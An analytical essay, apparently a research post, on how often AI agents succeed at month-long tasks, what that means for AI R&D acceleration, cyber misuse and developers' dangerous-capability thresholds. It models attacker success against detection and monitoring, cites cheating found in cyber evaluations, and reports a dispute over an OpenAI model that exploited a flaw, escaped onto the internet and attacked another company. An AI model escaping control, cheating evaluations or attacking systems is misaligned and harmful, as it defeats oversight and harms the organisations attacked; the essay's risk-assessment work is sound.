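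At 50%, the gap is a factor of about 17, from 40 hours to 2.4. Part of it may come from whose time is counted. METR times people who are new to a problem, and on METR's own code, newcomers took 5 to 18 times as long as insiders. If OpenAI's estimates refer to its own researchers, a 2.4-hour task there could correspond to 12 to 43 hours on METR's scale. OpenAI hasn't published enough to show how much of the gap this explains. Naam is right that we can't expect an agent with a 40-hour benchmark horizon to do half of a laboratory's week-long tasks.

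His figures also show how unreliable fitted tails are. A log-logistic curve with 80% success at 12 minutes and 50% at 2.4 hours has a β of about 0.56, and it predicts 9% success on month-long projects instead of 1.5%. Agents that often fail short tasks would seem more likely to complete very long ones. Impossible tasks and vague requests better explain the shallow slope.

### What METR found at Anthropic

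Success rates don't show how much research is speeding up, because some tasks matter more than others. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) tried to measure the overall pace. METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic over eleven weeks, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure near 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them.

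Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the data gave 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4, which could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than others.

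Outsiders also have trouble seeing the acceleration. Mowshowitz points out that the released models alone are consistent with a single jump at Mythos and otherwise unchanged progress, but that the unreleased ones make this explanation untenable. Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it wanted to protect information that could accelerate other developers. METR said much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the matter.

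METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and that it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. METR also thought that factors other than AI had influenced the speedup in late 2025. One may be the spread of reasoning models, which write out their thinking before answering. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found that these models had driven an acceleration in three of four capability measures.

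Anthropic's own estimates were similar. The company said in its public August risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. Both organisations used Anthropic's internal data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent measurements would be.

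Code volume is easier to observe but harder to interpret. Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) calculated from this that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output, assuming the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR disagreed, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. One reader of Kwa's post objected that making code easier to produce lets a team test more ideas but doesn't make the team any better at finding good ones.

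### From a doubling to a forecast

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its *AI 2027* scenario, used METR's assessment to revise its predictions. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) estimates that AI is speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. This matches 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale, since 2^0.8 is 1.74. Three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November 2026.

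The group then kept only the simulated futures in which the speedup was 1.7 in November. In those, the median arrival date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. The group defines this milestone as the point when a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on the best human researchers without AI. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. All the authors now expect the milestone in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. Previously, even the most bullish of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, gave it only a 50% chance of happening before 2029.

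These forecasts depend heavily on the size of the speedup due to AI, which is uncertain. At the low end of METR's range, a total speedup of 1.3 with 80% due to AI gives a factor of 1.23. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speedup of 1.15 to 1.3 this year, according to Mowshowitz, so 1.23 would not have surprised him much. The February 2027 date also comes from a small and extreme part of the model's simulations. When something happens that a model gave less than a 4% chance, the model itself may be wrong, and discarding the simulations in which it didn't happen doesn't correct the model. Lifland and colleagues looked for what had gone wrong and reached no strong conclusion.

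### How much could rare successes add?

Doubling the pace of progress takes more than doubling the work of researchers. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why with a simple model in which progress comes from more training compute and better algorithms. Suppose each contributes one unit a year, for a total of two. If compute keeps growing as before, reaching four units a year requires three from algorithms, so they must improve three times as fast.

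Finding better algorithms in turn takes both labour and computing for experiments. If the two matter equally, the rate of improvement is proportional to

√(labour × experimental compute)

Tripling the pace of progress with the same compute requires nine times the labour. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra estimates four to nine times. She raises this to about ten because faster progress uses up the easiest discoveries sooner. Anthropic's staff have informally reported a speedup of about 12 times from internal models.

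Suppose a laboratory makes 100 attempts a month per researcher at month-long projects, and 1% succeed. Each researcher gains one extra person-month of work each month, which doubles the laboratory's labour. As a rough estimate from the same model, algorithms would then improve 1.41 times as fast, and overall progress would be 1.21 times as fast. At $1,000 per attempt, this would cost $100,000 a month per researcher. In August, the comparable figure was about $13,000 for OpenAI's median researcher and more than $150,000 for the top tenth.

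This 21% gain doesn't account for the compute that failed attempts use on experiments. If failures use half of the laboratory's experimental compute, the product under the square root is 2 × 0.5 = 1, and the gain disappears. To supply Cotra's tenfold increase in labour, the laboratory would need 900 attempts a month per researcher, which would cost $900,000. The acceleration METR measured therefore almost certainly came from tasks that agents complete often or with human help.

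Rare successes could matter more if a few results were worth far more than the rest. A way to halve the cost of training would justify thousands of failed attempts. But most month-long projects by human experts don't produce anything that valuable, and the agent would succeed mostly at the easier ones. If one successful project in a hundred were a breakthrough, and the agent succeeded at 1% of projects whether or not they would yield one, the laboratory would need about 10,000 attempts per breakthrough.

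Rare successes could also matter more if the laboratory could build on each one. For example, a research programme might consist of twelve month-long projects, each depending on the one before. An agent with a 1% chance at each project would almost never complete all twelve in a single run. If the laboratory made 1,000 attempts at each project and started the next project from a success it had checked, it would complete the whole programme more than 99.9% of the time, perhaps within a couple of months.

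That calculation assumes the agent has some chance on every project. In the earlier beta-distribution example with a 2% average, a thousand attempts solved only 14% of tasks. A laboratory with twelve fixed projects would then almost certainly get stuck, usually on the first. A laboratory that could switch to whichever projects the agent could complete would keep producing results, though not necessarily the ones it needed. The variation in how difficult projects are for the agent therefore matters as much as its average success rate.

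### Does a tail estimate add anything?

METR's assessment covers the combined effect of everything agents contribute at Anthropic, including any rare successes. Direct measures like this are much better than an extrapolated success curve for estimating how fast research is going now. They also include the effect of the human guidance that makes many of the successes possible.

Forecasting when agents will do long projects routinely doesn't require a tail estimate either. OpenAI's rise from 23% to 46% multiplied the odds of success by 2.9. With β = 1, the horizon therefore doubled about every five months. At that rate, the unassisted 50% horizon would grow from 2.4 hours to one month (160 hours) after six more doublings, or about two and a half years, around mid-2029. This date is later than the AI Futures Project's forecast, partly because the extrapolation assumes that progress won't accelerate.

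The tail determines how much a laboratory could get from its agents before then by running them in bulk on work it can check. OpenAI's agents could succeed in about 15 of every thousand attempts, or in none. Current measures of acceleration wouldn't reveal the potential gain if laboratories hadn't yet tried running agents this way, so a company that started could speed up without releasing a better model. OpenAI says computing may become a more important limit as other bottlenecks ease, which would make the approach less attractive.

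Laboratories are well placed to measure the tail because they already have records of month-long projects their staff completed. They could restore the code and data as they stood when each project began, run an agent on the project without help, and compare its results with the staff's. If the agent attempted 300 past projects once each and never succeeded, that would put its average success rate below 1%, without the 24 years of work needed to time people on new tasks.

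The estimate would leave out projects the staff couldn't complete, which would probably raise the success rate, and any model trained on the company's later code might already have seen the answers. The laboratory would need to report separately on projects whose results a program can check, since those are the ones where a 1% success rate could be useful.

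## What would rare successes mean for misuse?

A laboratory that attempts a project a thousand times has to pay for the failures and pick out the good results. Somebody who wants to use an agent for harm has to do the same, and a failed attack can also expose the attacker.

### When is a low success rate enough?

A 1% success rate is enough for serious harm when one success is enough to cause the harm, attempts are cheap, the attacker can easily tell which attempt worked, and failures have no consequences for the attacker. Cyberattacks often meet all four conditions, while biological misuse mostly meets only the first.

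| Condition | Cyberattacks | Biological misuse |
|---|---|---|
| One success is enough | Often | Yes, with potentially far greater harm |
| Attempts are cheap | Usually, since they mainly use computing time | No, since they need materials, skilled work and months |
| Success shows itself | Usually at once | Rarely, without physical testing |
| Failures go unpunished | When nobody is watching | Seldom, since physical work leaves traces and can injure people |

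Cyberattacks differ on the last condition. Someone looking for a flaw in software can work on a private copy, where no defender sees the failures, but each attempt to break into a live network may set off an alarm.

Suppose a model's advice on a biology laboratory project is right one time in a hundred. If each attempt takes a month, a hundred attempts take more than eight years, and suppliers or colleagues could notice any of them. Reliable advice is therefore a greater concern in biology than rare success. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, reported in its 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* that models outperformed PhD-level experts on some chemistry and biology tests. Some of the work takes place on computers, where attempts are quick and easy to repeat. In October 2026, AISI published tests of whether coding agents could re-create specialised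 biological AI tools from limited information. But even with a perfect copy of such a tool, someone would still have to do the physical work.

### A race between success and detection

Let p be the chance that an attempt succeeds, and d the chance that defenders detect a failed attempt and stop the attacker. Each attempt has three possible outcomes. It succeeds with probability p, it fails and leads to detection with probability (1 − p)d, or it fails unnoticed and the attacker tries again. Unnoticed failures only delay the outcome, so the chance of succeeding before detection is

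p / (p + (1 − p)d)

With p = 1% and d = 5%, this is 0.01/(0.01 + 0.0495), or 17%. With d = 50%, it is 2%. If nobody were watching, a hundred attempts would produce at least one success 63% of the time, and the attacker could keep trying after that.

| Success rate per attempt | 1% of failures detected | 5% detected | 50% detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9% | 2% | 0.2% |
| 1% | 50% | 17% | 2% |
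| 10% | 92% | 69% | 18% |

When the chance of success and the chance that defenders notice a failure are both small, only their ratio matters. If a new model raises the success rate tenfold and defenders also become ten times as likely to notice a failure, they are about as safe as before.

The formula assumes that attempts are independent, with the same p and d each time, and that the first detection ends the campaign. Real attacks break these assumptions in several ways. For one, detection varies a lot between targets. Red teams from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, which stage attacks to test defences, broke into two critical infrastructure organisations, and only one detected and contained the initial intrusion (The Hacker News, *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing*, 2026). Suppose half of all organisations never notice a failed attempt and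 the other half always do. Using the average detection rate of 50%, the formula gives the attacker a 2% chance of success. The true average chance is about 50%, because a persistent attacker eventually succeeds against every organisation that notices nothing.

Uneven success rates have the opposite effect, because repeated attempts don't help against a target the agent can never break into. Both numbers can also change during a campaign, as attackers learn from their failures and defenders learn what to look for. An attacker who is detected and stopped at one organisation may still move on to another. Detection may also come in time to undo a success. If defenders were as likely to catch a success before it did harm as they are to catch a failure, the 17% would fall only to 16%, but the 2% would fall to 1%.

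### Completed attacks on simulated networks

AISI measures p fairly directly. It builds cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks where an agent has to carry out a whole attack without human help, and counts how many attempts reach the final goal.

The Last Ones is a 32-step attack on a small corporate network. The news site gentic.news reports that AISI estimates a human would need about 20 hours to complete it, while *Frontier AI Cyber Capabilities*, a set of notes on AISI's earlier work, puts the estimate at about 14. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes Cooling Tower as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. Zero Energy, the newest range, simulates a company doing sensitive research. Unlike the others, it has strong security controls and no planted way in.

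| Range | Model | Full completions | Human time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 | 14 to 20 hours |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 | 14 to 20 hours |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 14 to 20 hours |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 | none reported |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | none | none reported |
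| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | none reported |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | none reported |

The later results on the first two ranges come from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), and those on the third come from its post *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026). A twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra ended early because of an unrelated fault.

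These samples are too small to measure a rare success. Three completions in ten attempts are consistent with a true success rate from 7% to 65%. Ten failures in ten attempts are consistent with a rate as high as 26%. An agent with a 1% success rate would fail all ten attempts 90% of the time. AISI also found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so a single completion in a long series of failures would need careful checking.

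GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, never succeeded on Zero Energy, while GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all eleven runs, which implies a true success rate of at least 76%. A log-logistic curve with β = 1 would take about two years at the recent pace to rise from 1% to 50%, but that curve describes an average over many tasks, and success on a single task can rise much faster. The period of rare success may therefore be too short to give much warning. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures are also only weak evidence that it couldn't do the task. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), AISI said the model might have succeeded with more time, more text or different prompting.

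Cost would not have prevented repeated attempts. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. At $168 per run, an agent that succeeded in 1% of runs would cost about $17,000 per success on average.

The ranges leave out d almost entirely. Zorz (2026) notes in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that Zero Energy had automated protection but no people or AI systems responding to incidents. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and a configuration error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. The network was also smaller than most real ones.

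Speed would matter against an active security team. If defenders had a 5% chance of noticing an intruder in each hour, a 15.4-hour run would finish unnoticed 45% of the time and a 42.6-hour run 11% of the time. A faster agent can therefore be more dangerous than a slower one with the same success rate on the range. AISI plans to add active defences to its ranges, which would let it measure detection as well as success.

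### Time horizons for offensive security

In *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity*, Peters (2025) applied METR's method to shorter security tasks, using five benchmarks whose tasks would take an expert between half a second and 25 hours. The best models succeeded half the time on tasks that take an expert six minutes, and this time horizon had been doubling about every five months. In a follow-up post, *Extending cyber task horizons* (2025), Peters acknowledged that each model in the first study had made only one attempt per task and that the human times relied on estimates.

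In 2026 Lyptus Research repeated the exercise with ten professional security experts. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports a 50% horizon of about three hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, with a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024. Both models were limited to two million tokens per task. When the firm reran GPT-5.3 Codex's failed tasks with a limit of ten million, the model's horizon rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5, according to the summary *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*. Some of that gain may come from the second attempt rather than the higher limit.

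The change in budget greatly affects the predicted success rate on very long tasks. With a log-logistic curve and β = 1, increasing the horizon from 3.1 to 10.5 hours raises the success rate on month-long tasks from 1.9% to 6%. With a Weibull curve and κ = 0.7, the rate rises from about one in 57,000 to nearly 1%. An evaluator who sets a low budget could therefore greatly underestimate what a well-funded attacker could do.

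AISI keeps its budget low, at 2.5 million tokens per task, so that it can compare models over time. It reports 80% horizons, such as 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In February 2026 it estimated that the 80% horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, and the next models exceeded that trend. But the suite's longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time. With no token limit, the best models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon or use the suite to estimate their rare successes on longer tasks.

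### The HAWK attack

A single success can be worthwhile even if it is expensive, as a result from legitimate research shows. HAWK is an experimental digital signature system designed to withstand quantum computers. It had survived two years of expert review as a candidate for a US standard. In *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026), Anthropic announced an attack that effectively halves HAWK's key strength. For the smallest version, the expected work needed to recover a key fell from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. The larger versions remain impractical to break, and no deployed system used HAWK.

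One researcher worked with Mythos Preview, which needed about 60 hours and $100,000 of model use to find, develop and verify the attack. The researcher had a background in theoretical computer science but wasn't an expert in this branch of cryptography, and mostly gave advice on managing the project. Several copies of the model worked together. One dismissed the crucial idea as infeasible, but another made it work.

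The attack was easy to check because the researchers could run it from start to finish. Anthropic's second result, an improved attack on a weakened version of the AES cipher, cost about the same to discover but was much harder to confirm. It requires 2^105 chosen messages, so nobody can run it. Two researchers spent nearly a month becoming confident it was correct.

Anthropic doesn't say how many similar searches failed, so nobody can calculate a success rate from these results. If one search in a hundred worked, each success would cost $10 million on average. The true rate may be much higher, since Anthropic also found practical attacks on weakened versions of two other ciphers and smaller improvements on several more. The success on HAWK may have been expensive but not rare.

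For misuse, a search like this would meet three of the four conditions. One valuable flaw could be enough, the attacker could tell when an attack worked, and the owners of the system wouldn't see the failures. The cost would exclude many attackers, though not governments or well-funded criminal groups. The company providing the model would also have 60 hours to notice the unusual activity.

### Do averages understate the risk?

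The case for worrying about rare successes is strongest for finding software flaws. Irregular, a security company, tests models on real software and hardware without planting any flaws. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, it reported that most medium and hard challenges remained unsolved and that GPT-6 Astra solved none in the hardest category. Yet the model found and exploited several previously unknown vulnerabilities, some of them in widely deployed software. A benchmark score counts such a flaw as one solved challenge, even if millions of people use the software.

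The average success rate is still useful when an attacker doesn't care which organisation they break into, since multiplying it by the number of targets gives the expected number of break-ins. At a 1% success rate, attempts against 10,000 organisations would produce an expected 100 break-ins. The 50% horizon is more misleading, because people can easily mistake it for the limit of what an agent can do. Neither figure is enough for someone defending a particular organisation, whose network may be much easier or harder to attack than the average.

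The main objection is that access limits, monitoring and the practical difficulty of causing harm matter more than the success rate. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards than those in AISI's test. According to Thesis9, approved security users can get a more permissive version, but OpenAI still monitors its use. Each attempt gives the provider another chance to notice misuse, so monitoring works best against attackers with the lowest success rates, who need the most attempts.

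Recent attacks partly support this objection. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. The tools are cheap to run at scale but, at least for now, noisy and easy to detect. The attacks exploited no new weaknesses, and the NCSC said ordinary good practice could have prevented nearly all the incidents it had seen. Most of the harm so far therefore seems to come from easy attacks on poorly defended organisations, rather than from rare successes on long and difficult ones. This could change quickly. As late as 22 September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that nobody had observed a rise in attacks comparable to the record rate of software patches.

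Access limits also won't work for long if others can soon download a similar model. Anyone can run an open-weight model on their own computers. AISI found that the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap held, open-weight models would match GPT-6.2 Astra between March and June 2027. AISI cautions that its finding can't be used to predict whether open-weight models will reproduce the most recent jumps in performance. If they do, an attacker could make any number of attempts without a provider noticing, and only the target's own defences would determine d.

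## When should a dangerous-capability threshold count as crossed?

Leading AI developers have policies that require stronger safeguards once a model reaches a stated level of dangerous ability. Rare successes make these policies hard to apply. An agent that completes a dangerous project once in a hundred attempts is, in one sense, able to do it, but an evaluator who runs it ten times will probably see only failures.

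### What the thresholds specify

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose current version took effect in July, sets two alternative conditions for crossing its threshold for automated AI research. The first is that a model could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. The second is that the pace of AI progress doubles, plausibly in large part because of automated research rather than extra staff or computing. Anthropic must "observe or expect" this doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

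A doubled pace means as much progress in one year as in two years at baseline. If training compute and algorithmic efficiency each normally triple in a year, their product grows ninefold, so a doubled pace would mean 81-fold growth in a year. The new pace must be double both the pace Anthropic would expect without much help from AI and the fastest pace it has seen without such help over at least three model generations.

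Neither route specifies a minimum success rate, but the cost limit implies one. An expert's month costs $16,000 at $100 an hour, so a factor of five allows $80,000 per completed project. If checking results costs nothing, an agent that costs $1,000 per attempt must succeed at least 1.25% of the time to stay within that limit. At $100 per attempt, the minimum is 0.125%.

Anthropic has two misuse thresholds, both for chemical and biological weapons. A model meets the lower one if it can "significantly help" people with basic technical training to make and use such weapons. It meets the higher one if it can replace the rare specialist whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon. Anthropic doesn't quantify "significantly", and its table of thresholds doesn't include one for cyberattacks. The company also says it can't yet specify in detail which evaluations it will use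 to decide whether a model has met a threshold.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines two capability levels, High and Critical. OpenAI won't deploy a High model until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk, and a Critical model needs safeguards even during development. In AI research, a model is High if it is as useful as giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. It is Critical if it is a superhuman research scientist or makes research five times as fast as in 2024 for several months. In cybersecurity, a Critical model can find and exploit unknown flaws in "many" hardened critical systems without human help. OpenAI tries to test each model at the full ability an attacker could draw out, but it doesn't state how often a model must succeed to reach either level.

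Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* defines its critical levels as the minimum abilities a model would need to cause severe harm if nobody took precautions. In the September 2025 version, a model reaches one research level when it has substantially accelerated AI development, and another when it can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at comparable cost. The misuse levels refer to additional expected harm, which is the probability of an event multiplied by the damage, so a 1% chance of a very large harm could count. Google DeepMind (2025) uses early-warning evaluations and applies some safeguards before a model reaches a critical level. In April 2026 it added "tracked" capability levels in some areas, such as stealth. According to the commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the updated framework still relies on internal judgment, with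 little outside accountability.

The European Commission published a code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Developers who sign it must define their own measurable risk tiers based on what models can do, and include a safety margin for weak testing and for improvements made after the tests. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets the code, has tiers for cyberattacks, mass-casualty weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control, but no separate tier for AI research.

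| Rules | Success rate | Number of attempts | Effort to draw out ability | Safety margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | None | None, but a cost limit | None in the thresholds | No figure, but expected progress counts |
| OpenAI | None | None | As much as an attacker could manage | No figure |
| Google DeepMind | None | None | Evaluators give the model tools and other aids | No figure, but early-warning tests |
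| EU code | None | None | At least as much as realistic misusers could manage | Required, but developers choose its size |

Anthropic used to state its margin more explicitly. Under the May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, a model could stay under the company's basic safeguards only if its abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds.

### One agent, three verdicts

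Suppose a rule required stronger safeguards for any agent that completes at least 1% of 160-hour tasks. For an agent with a 12-hour horizon, a constant hazard predicts a success rate of 0.01%, the Weibull curve with κ = 0.7 predicts 1.4%, and the log-logistic curve with β = 1 predicts 7%. The agent would therefore cross the threshold under the Weibull and log-logistic curves but not under a constant hazard. Raising κ slightly, to 0.8, lowers the Weibull prediction to 0.4%, which would put the agent back below the threshold.

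The choice of curve also affects when the rule takes effect. An agent reaches the 1% line at a 50% horizon of 1.6 hours on the log-logistic curve, 10.7 hours on the Weibull curve and 24 hours under a constant hazard. If horizons double every 3.6 months, the rule would take effect 14 months earlier on the log-logistic curve than under a constant hazard. OpenAI's o3, which had a horizon of 110 minutes in early 2025, would already have triggered the rule on the log-logistic curve.

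Whether a threshold counts as crossed also depends on the statistic used, which could be the average success rate, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts (pass@100), or the highest success rate consistent with the evidence. The last row of the table uses a horizon of 66 hours because that was the upper limit of METR's 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6.

| Statistic for 160-hour tasks | Constant hazard | Weibull, κ = 0.7 | Log-logistic, β = 1 |
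|---|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 0.01% | 1.4% | 7% |
| pass@100, if all tasks are equally hard | 0.96% | 76% | 99.9% |
| Average success rate at the upper limit of the horizon | 19% | 28% | 29% |

At the upper limit, every curve puts the agent far above the threshold. With pass@100, the constant-hazard agent is just below the threshold and would cross it with four more attempts. A rule that uses pass@n should therefore base n on the budget of the people it is meant to stop. For example, someone with $1 million can make 1,000 attempts at $1,000 each.

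Running the agent on month-long tasks means the evaluator doesn't have to rely on a curve, but the choice of statistic still matters. Suppose the agent tries 300 different tasks once each and succeeds at one. Its estimated success rate is 0.33%, below the line, but the 95% upper bound is 1.6%, above it. The next table shows how often three versions of the rule would trigger for an agent whose true rate is below the line and for one whose true rate is above it.

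| The rule triggers if | Successes needed in 300 runs | Chance of triggering at a true rate of 0.3% | Chance of triggering at a true rate of 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| the 95% upper bound is above 1% | 1 | 59% | 99.8% |
| the estimated rate is at least 1% | 3 | 6% | 94% |
| the 95% lower bound is above 1% | 7 | almost zero | 39% |

Using the upper bound puts the burden of proof on whoever thinks the agent is safe. This rule almost never misses the dangerous agent, but it gives a false alarm for most agents with a 0.3% success rate. Using the lower bound formalizes waiting for repeatable success, and it misses the agent with a 2% success rate three times in five.

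### Acting early or waiting for proof

The main reason to act on an estimate is that it gives a developer time to improve its security and monitoring. At the recent pace, the three curves imply that the success rate on month-long projects would take between ten months and two years to rise from 1% to 50%. A second reason is that a developer can lift safeguards that turn out to be unnecessary, but can't undo the theft of a model or a successful attack.

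Anthropic's threshold for research allows this kind of early action, since an expected doubling is enough to cross it. Early action matters, Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, because by the time benchmark scores show faster progress, the research behind them is already finished. Zinner also notes that Anthropic warned investors in October that it might not identify a significant acceleration until afterwards, and added a week later that this had already happened. METR made a related recommendation in its review of Anthropic's February risk report, asking for evidence that would give earlier warning of AI progress.

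The first argument for waiting is that the estimates are weak. A developer that wanted to avoid the 1% rule could choose a constant hazard, or a Weibull curve with κ = 0.8 instead of 0.7, and defend either choice with published analyses. An outsider who wanted a model restricted could choose the log-logistic curve. Fixing the curve and the statistic before testing the model would remove much of this freedom, but the chosen curve could still be wrong.

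The essay *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* proposes that independent bodies decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, and that developers commit to more concrete thresholds in advance. In OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5, the safety document published with the model, AI self-improvement was the only risk category that no outside evaluator had tested. One difficulty with outside checks, Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, is that companies don't make standardised claims about risk that anyone could clearly verify or refute. A stated success rate on a stated class of tasks would be such a claim, even if the first estimates were poor.

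False alarms have drawbacks too. Anthropic argues in its policy that if one developer paused while others continued with weaker protections, the world could become less safe. That argument counts against a rule that makes a company stop, but much less against one that requires better monitoring. For automated AI research, Anthropic plans to log and analyse all critical development work, attempt ambitious security projects and submit its reports to outside review. Most of these measures would be useful even if the alarm were false. Anthropic also suggests that earlier or more easily measured thresholds might sensibly trigger milder versions of them, and a tail estimate would suit such a threshold.

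Waiting for a threshold to be met can take a long time. Under OpenAI's speedup criterion, a model counts as Critical only after progress has run at five times its 2024 pace for several months. Three months at that speed would bring as much progress as 15 months at the 2024 pace.

An observed success does not always settle whether a threshold has been crossed, either. In July 2026, Fortune reported a dispute over an OpenAI model that had exploited a previously unknown flaw in OpenAI's own code, escaped onto the internet and attacked another company. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that if this did not count as Critical, OpenAI needed to say much more about how the threshold works. Another expert thought the threshold might require a more severe kind of flaw, such as one that gives deep control over an operating system. OpenAI had been treating GPT-5.6, its newest model at the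 time, as High. Nobody can calculate a success rate from one incident without knowing how many opportunities a model had to do something similar.

### A rule for deciding

Let q be the probability that the agent's true success rate is above the line. Let M be the cost of a miss, meaning that the developer does nothing and the rate is above the line. Let F be the cost of a false alarm. If the developer acts, its expected cost from mistakes is (1 − q)F. If it waits, the expected cost is qM. Acting is better when

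qM > (1 − q)F

which rearranges to

q > F / (F + M)

The developer should act once q is above 10% if a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, or once q is above 50% if the two are equally bad.

For the agent with an estimated 12-hour horizon, q can come from METR's interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Treat the interval as a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with a wider upper half. The chance that the true horizon is long enough for the agent to be over the 1% line is then 21% under a constant hazard, 61% on the Weibull curve and almost 100% on the log-logistic. An evaluator who gives the constant hazard a weight of 10% and the other two 45% each gets

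q = 0.10 × 0.21 + 0.45 × 0.61 + 0.45 × 1.00 ≈ 0.75

The developer should then act unless a false alarm is about three times as bad as a miss. An evaluator who relied only on the constant hazard would have q = 0.21 and would act only if a miss were nearly four times as bad as a false alarm. Both values of q leave out uncertainty about κ and β.

The same reasoning shows when to test further. Suppose q = 0.75 and M = 3F, and assume for simplicity that the true rate is either 2% or 0.3%. Without more evidence, the developer should act, at an expected cost of 0.25F. Now suppose it can first run the agent once on each of 300 month-long tasks. Updating q by Bayes' rule, it should act after two or more successes and wait after none or one. That policy misses the 2% agent 1.7% of the time and gives a false alarm for the 0.3% agent 23% of the time, so the expected cost becomes

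0.75 × 0.017 × 3F + 0.25 × 0.23 × F ≈ 0.09F

The test saves about 0.16F, where F is the cost of a false alarm. The test itself costs $5.1 million, at $1,000 per run plus $16,000 for a person to complete each task, so it is worth doing if a false alarm would cost more than about $33 million. A laboratory that reused projects its staff had already completed would pay only for the runs, about $300,000, which would lower that threshold to about $2 million. Reviewers would also have to remove false successes, because two false successes would be enough to trigger the rule.

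If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the developer should act whenever q is above about 1%. The 300-run test is then not worth paying for, because even 300 failures in a row would leave q at 1.7%. It would take about 330 failures in a row to justify waiting. Testing also takes time, so a developer that starts with q above the cutoff should put the safeguards in place first and use the results to decide whether to lift them.

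The rule is too crude for agents near the line, where mistaking a rate of 0.9% for 1.1% does little harm. A fuller calculation would weight a miss more heavily the higher the true success rate. The rule also requires someone to choose a value for M, and people who disagree about how dangerous AI is will disagree about that value by far more than a factor of ten.

### How developers reached recent verdicts

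Anthropic's February 2026 report concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed a very low risk from automated research. Part of its evidence was a survey of how its staff used the model. METR found that the survey was weak evidence about overall risk because the sample was small and the questions were too coarse and poorly framed. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR still agreed with the conclusion because of evidence that appeared later, including its own evaluations and the lack of public reports that the model had automated research in any key field. The lack of such reports is reasonable evidence against routine success but much weaker evidence against rare success, since hardly anyone gives an agent the same month-long project a hundred times.

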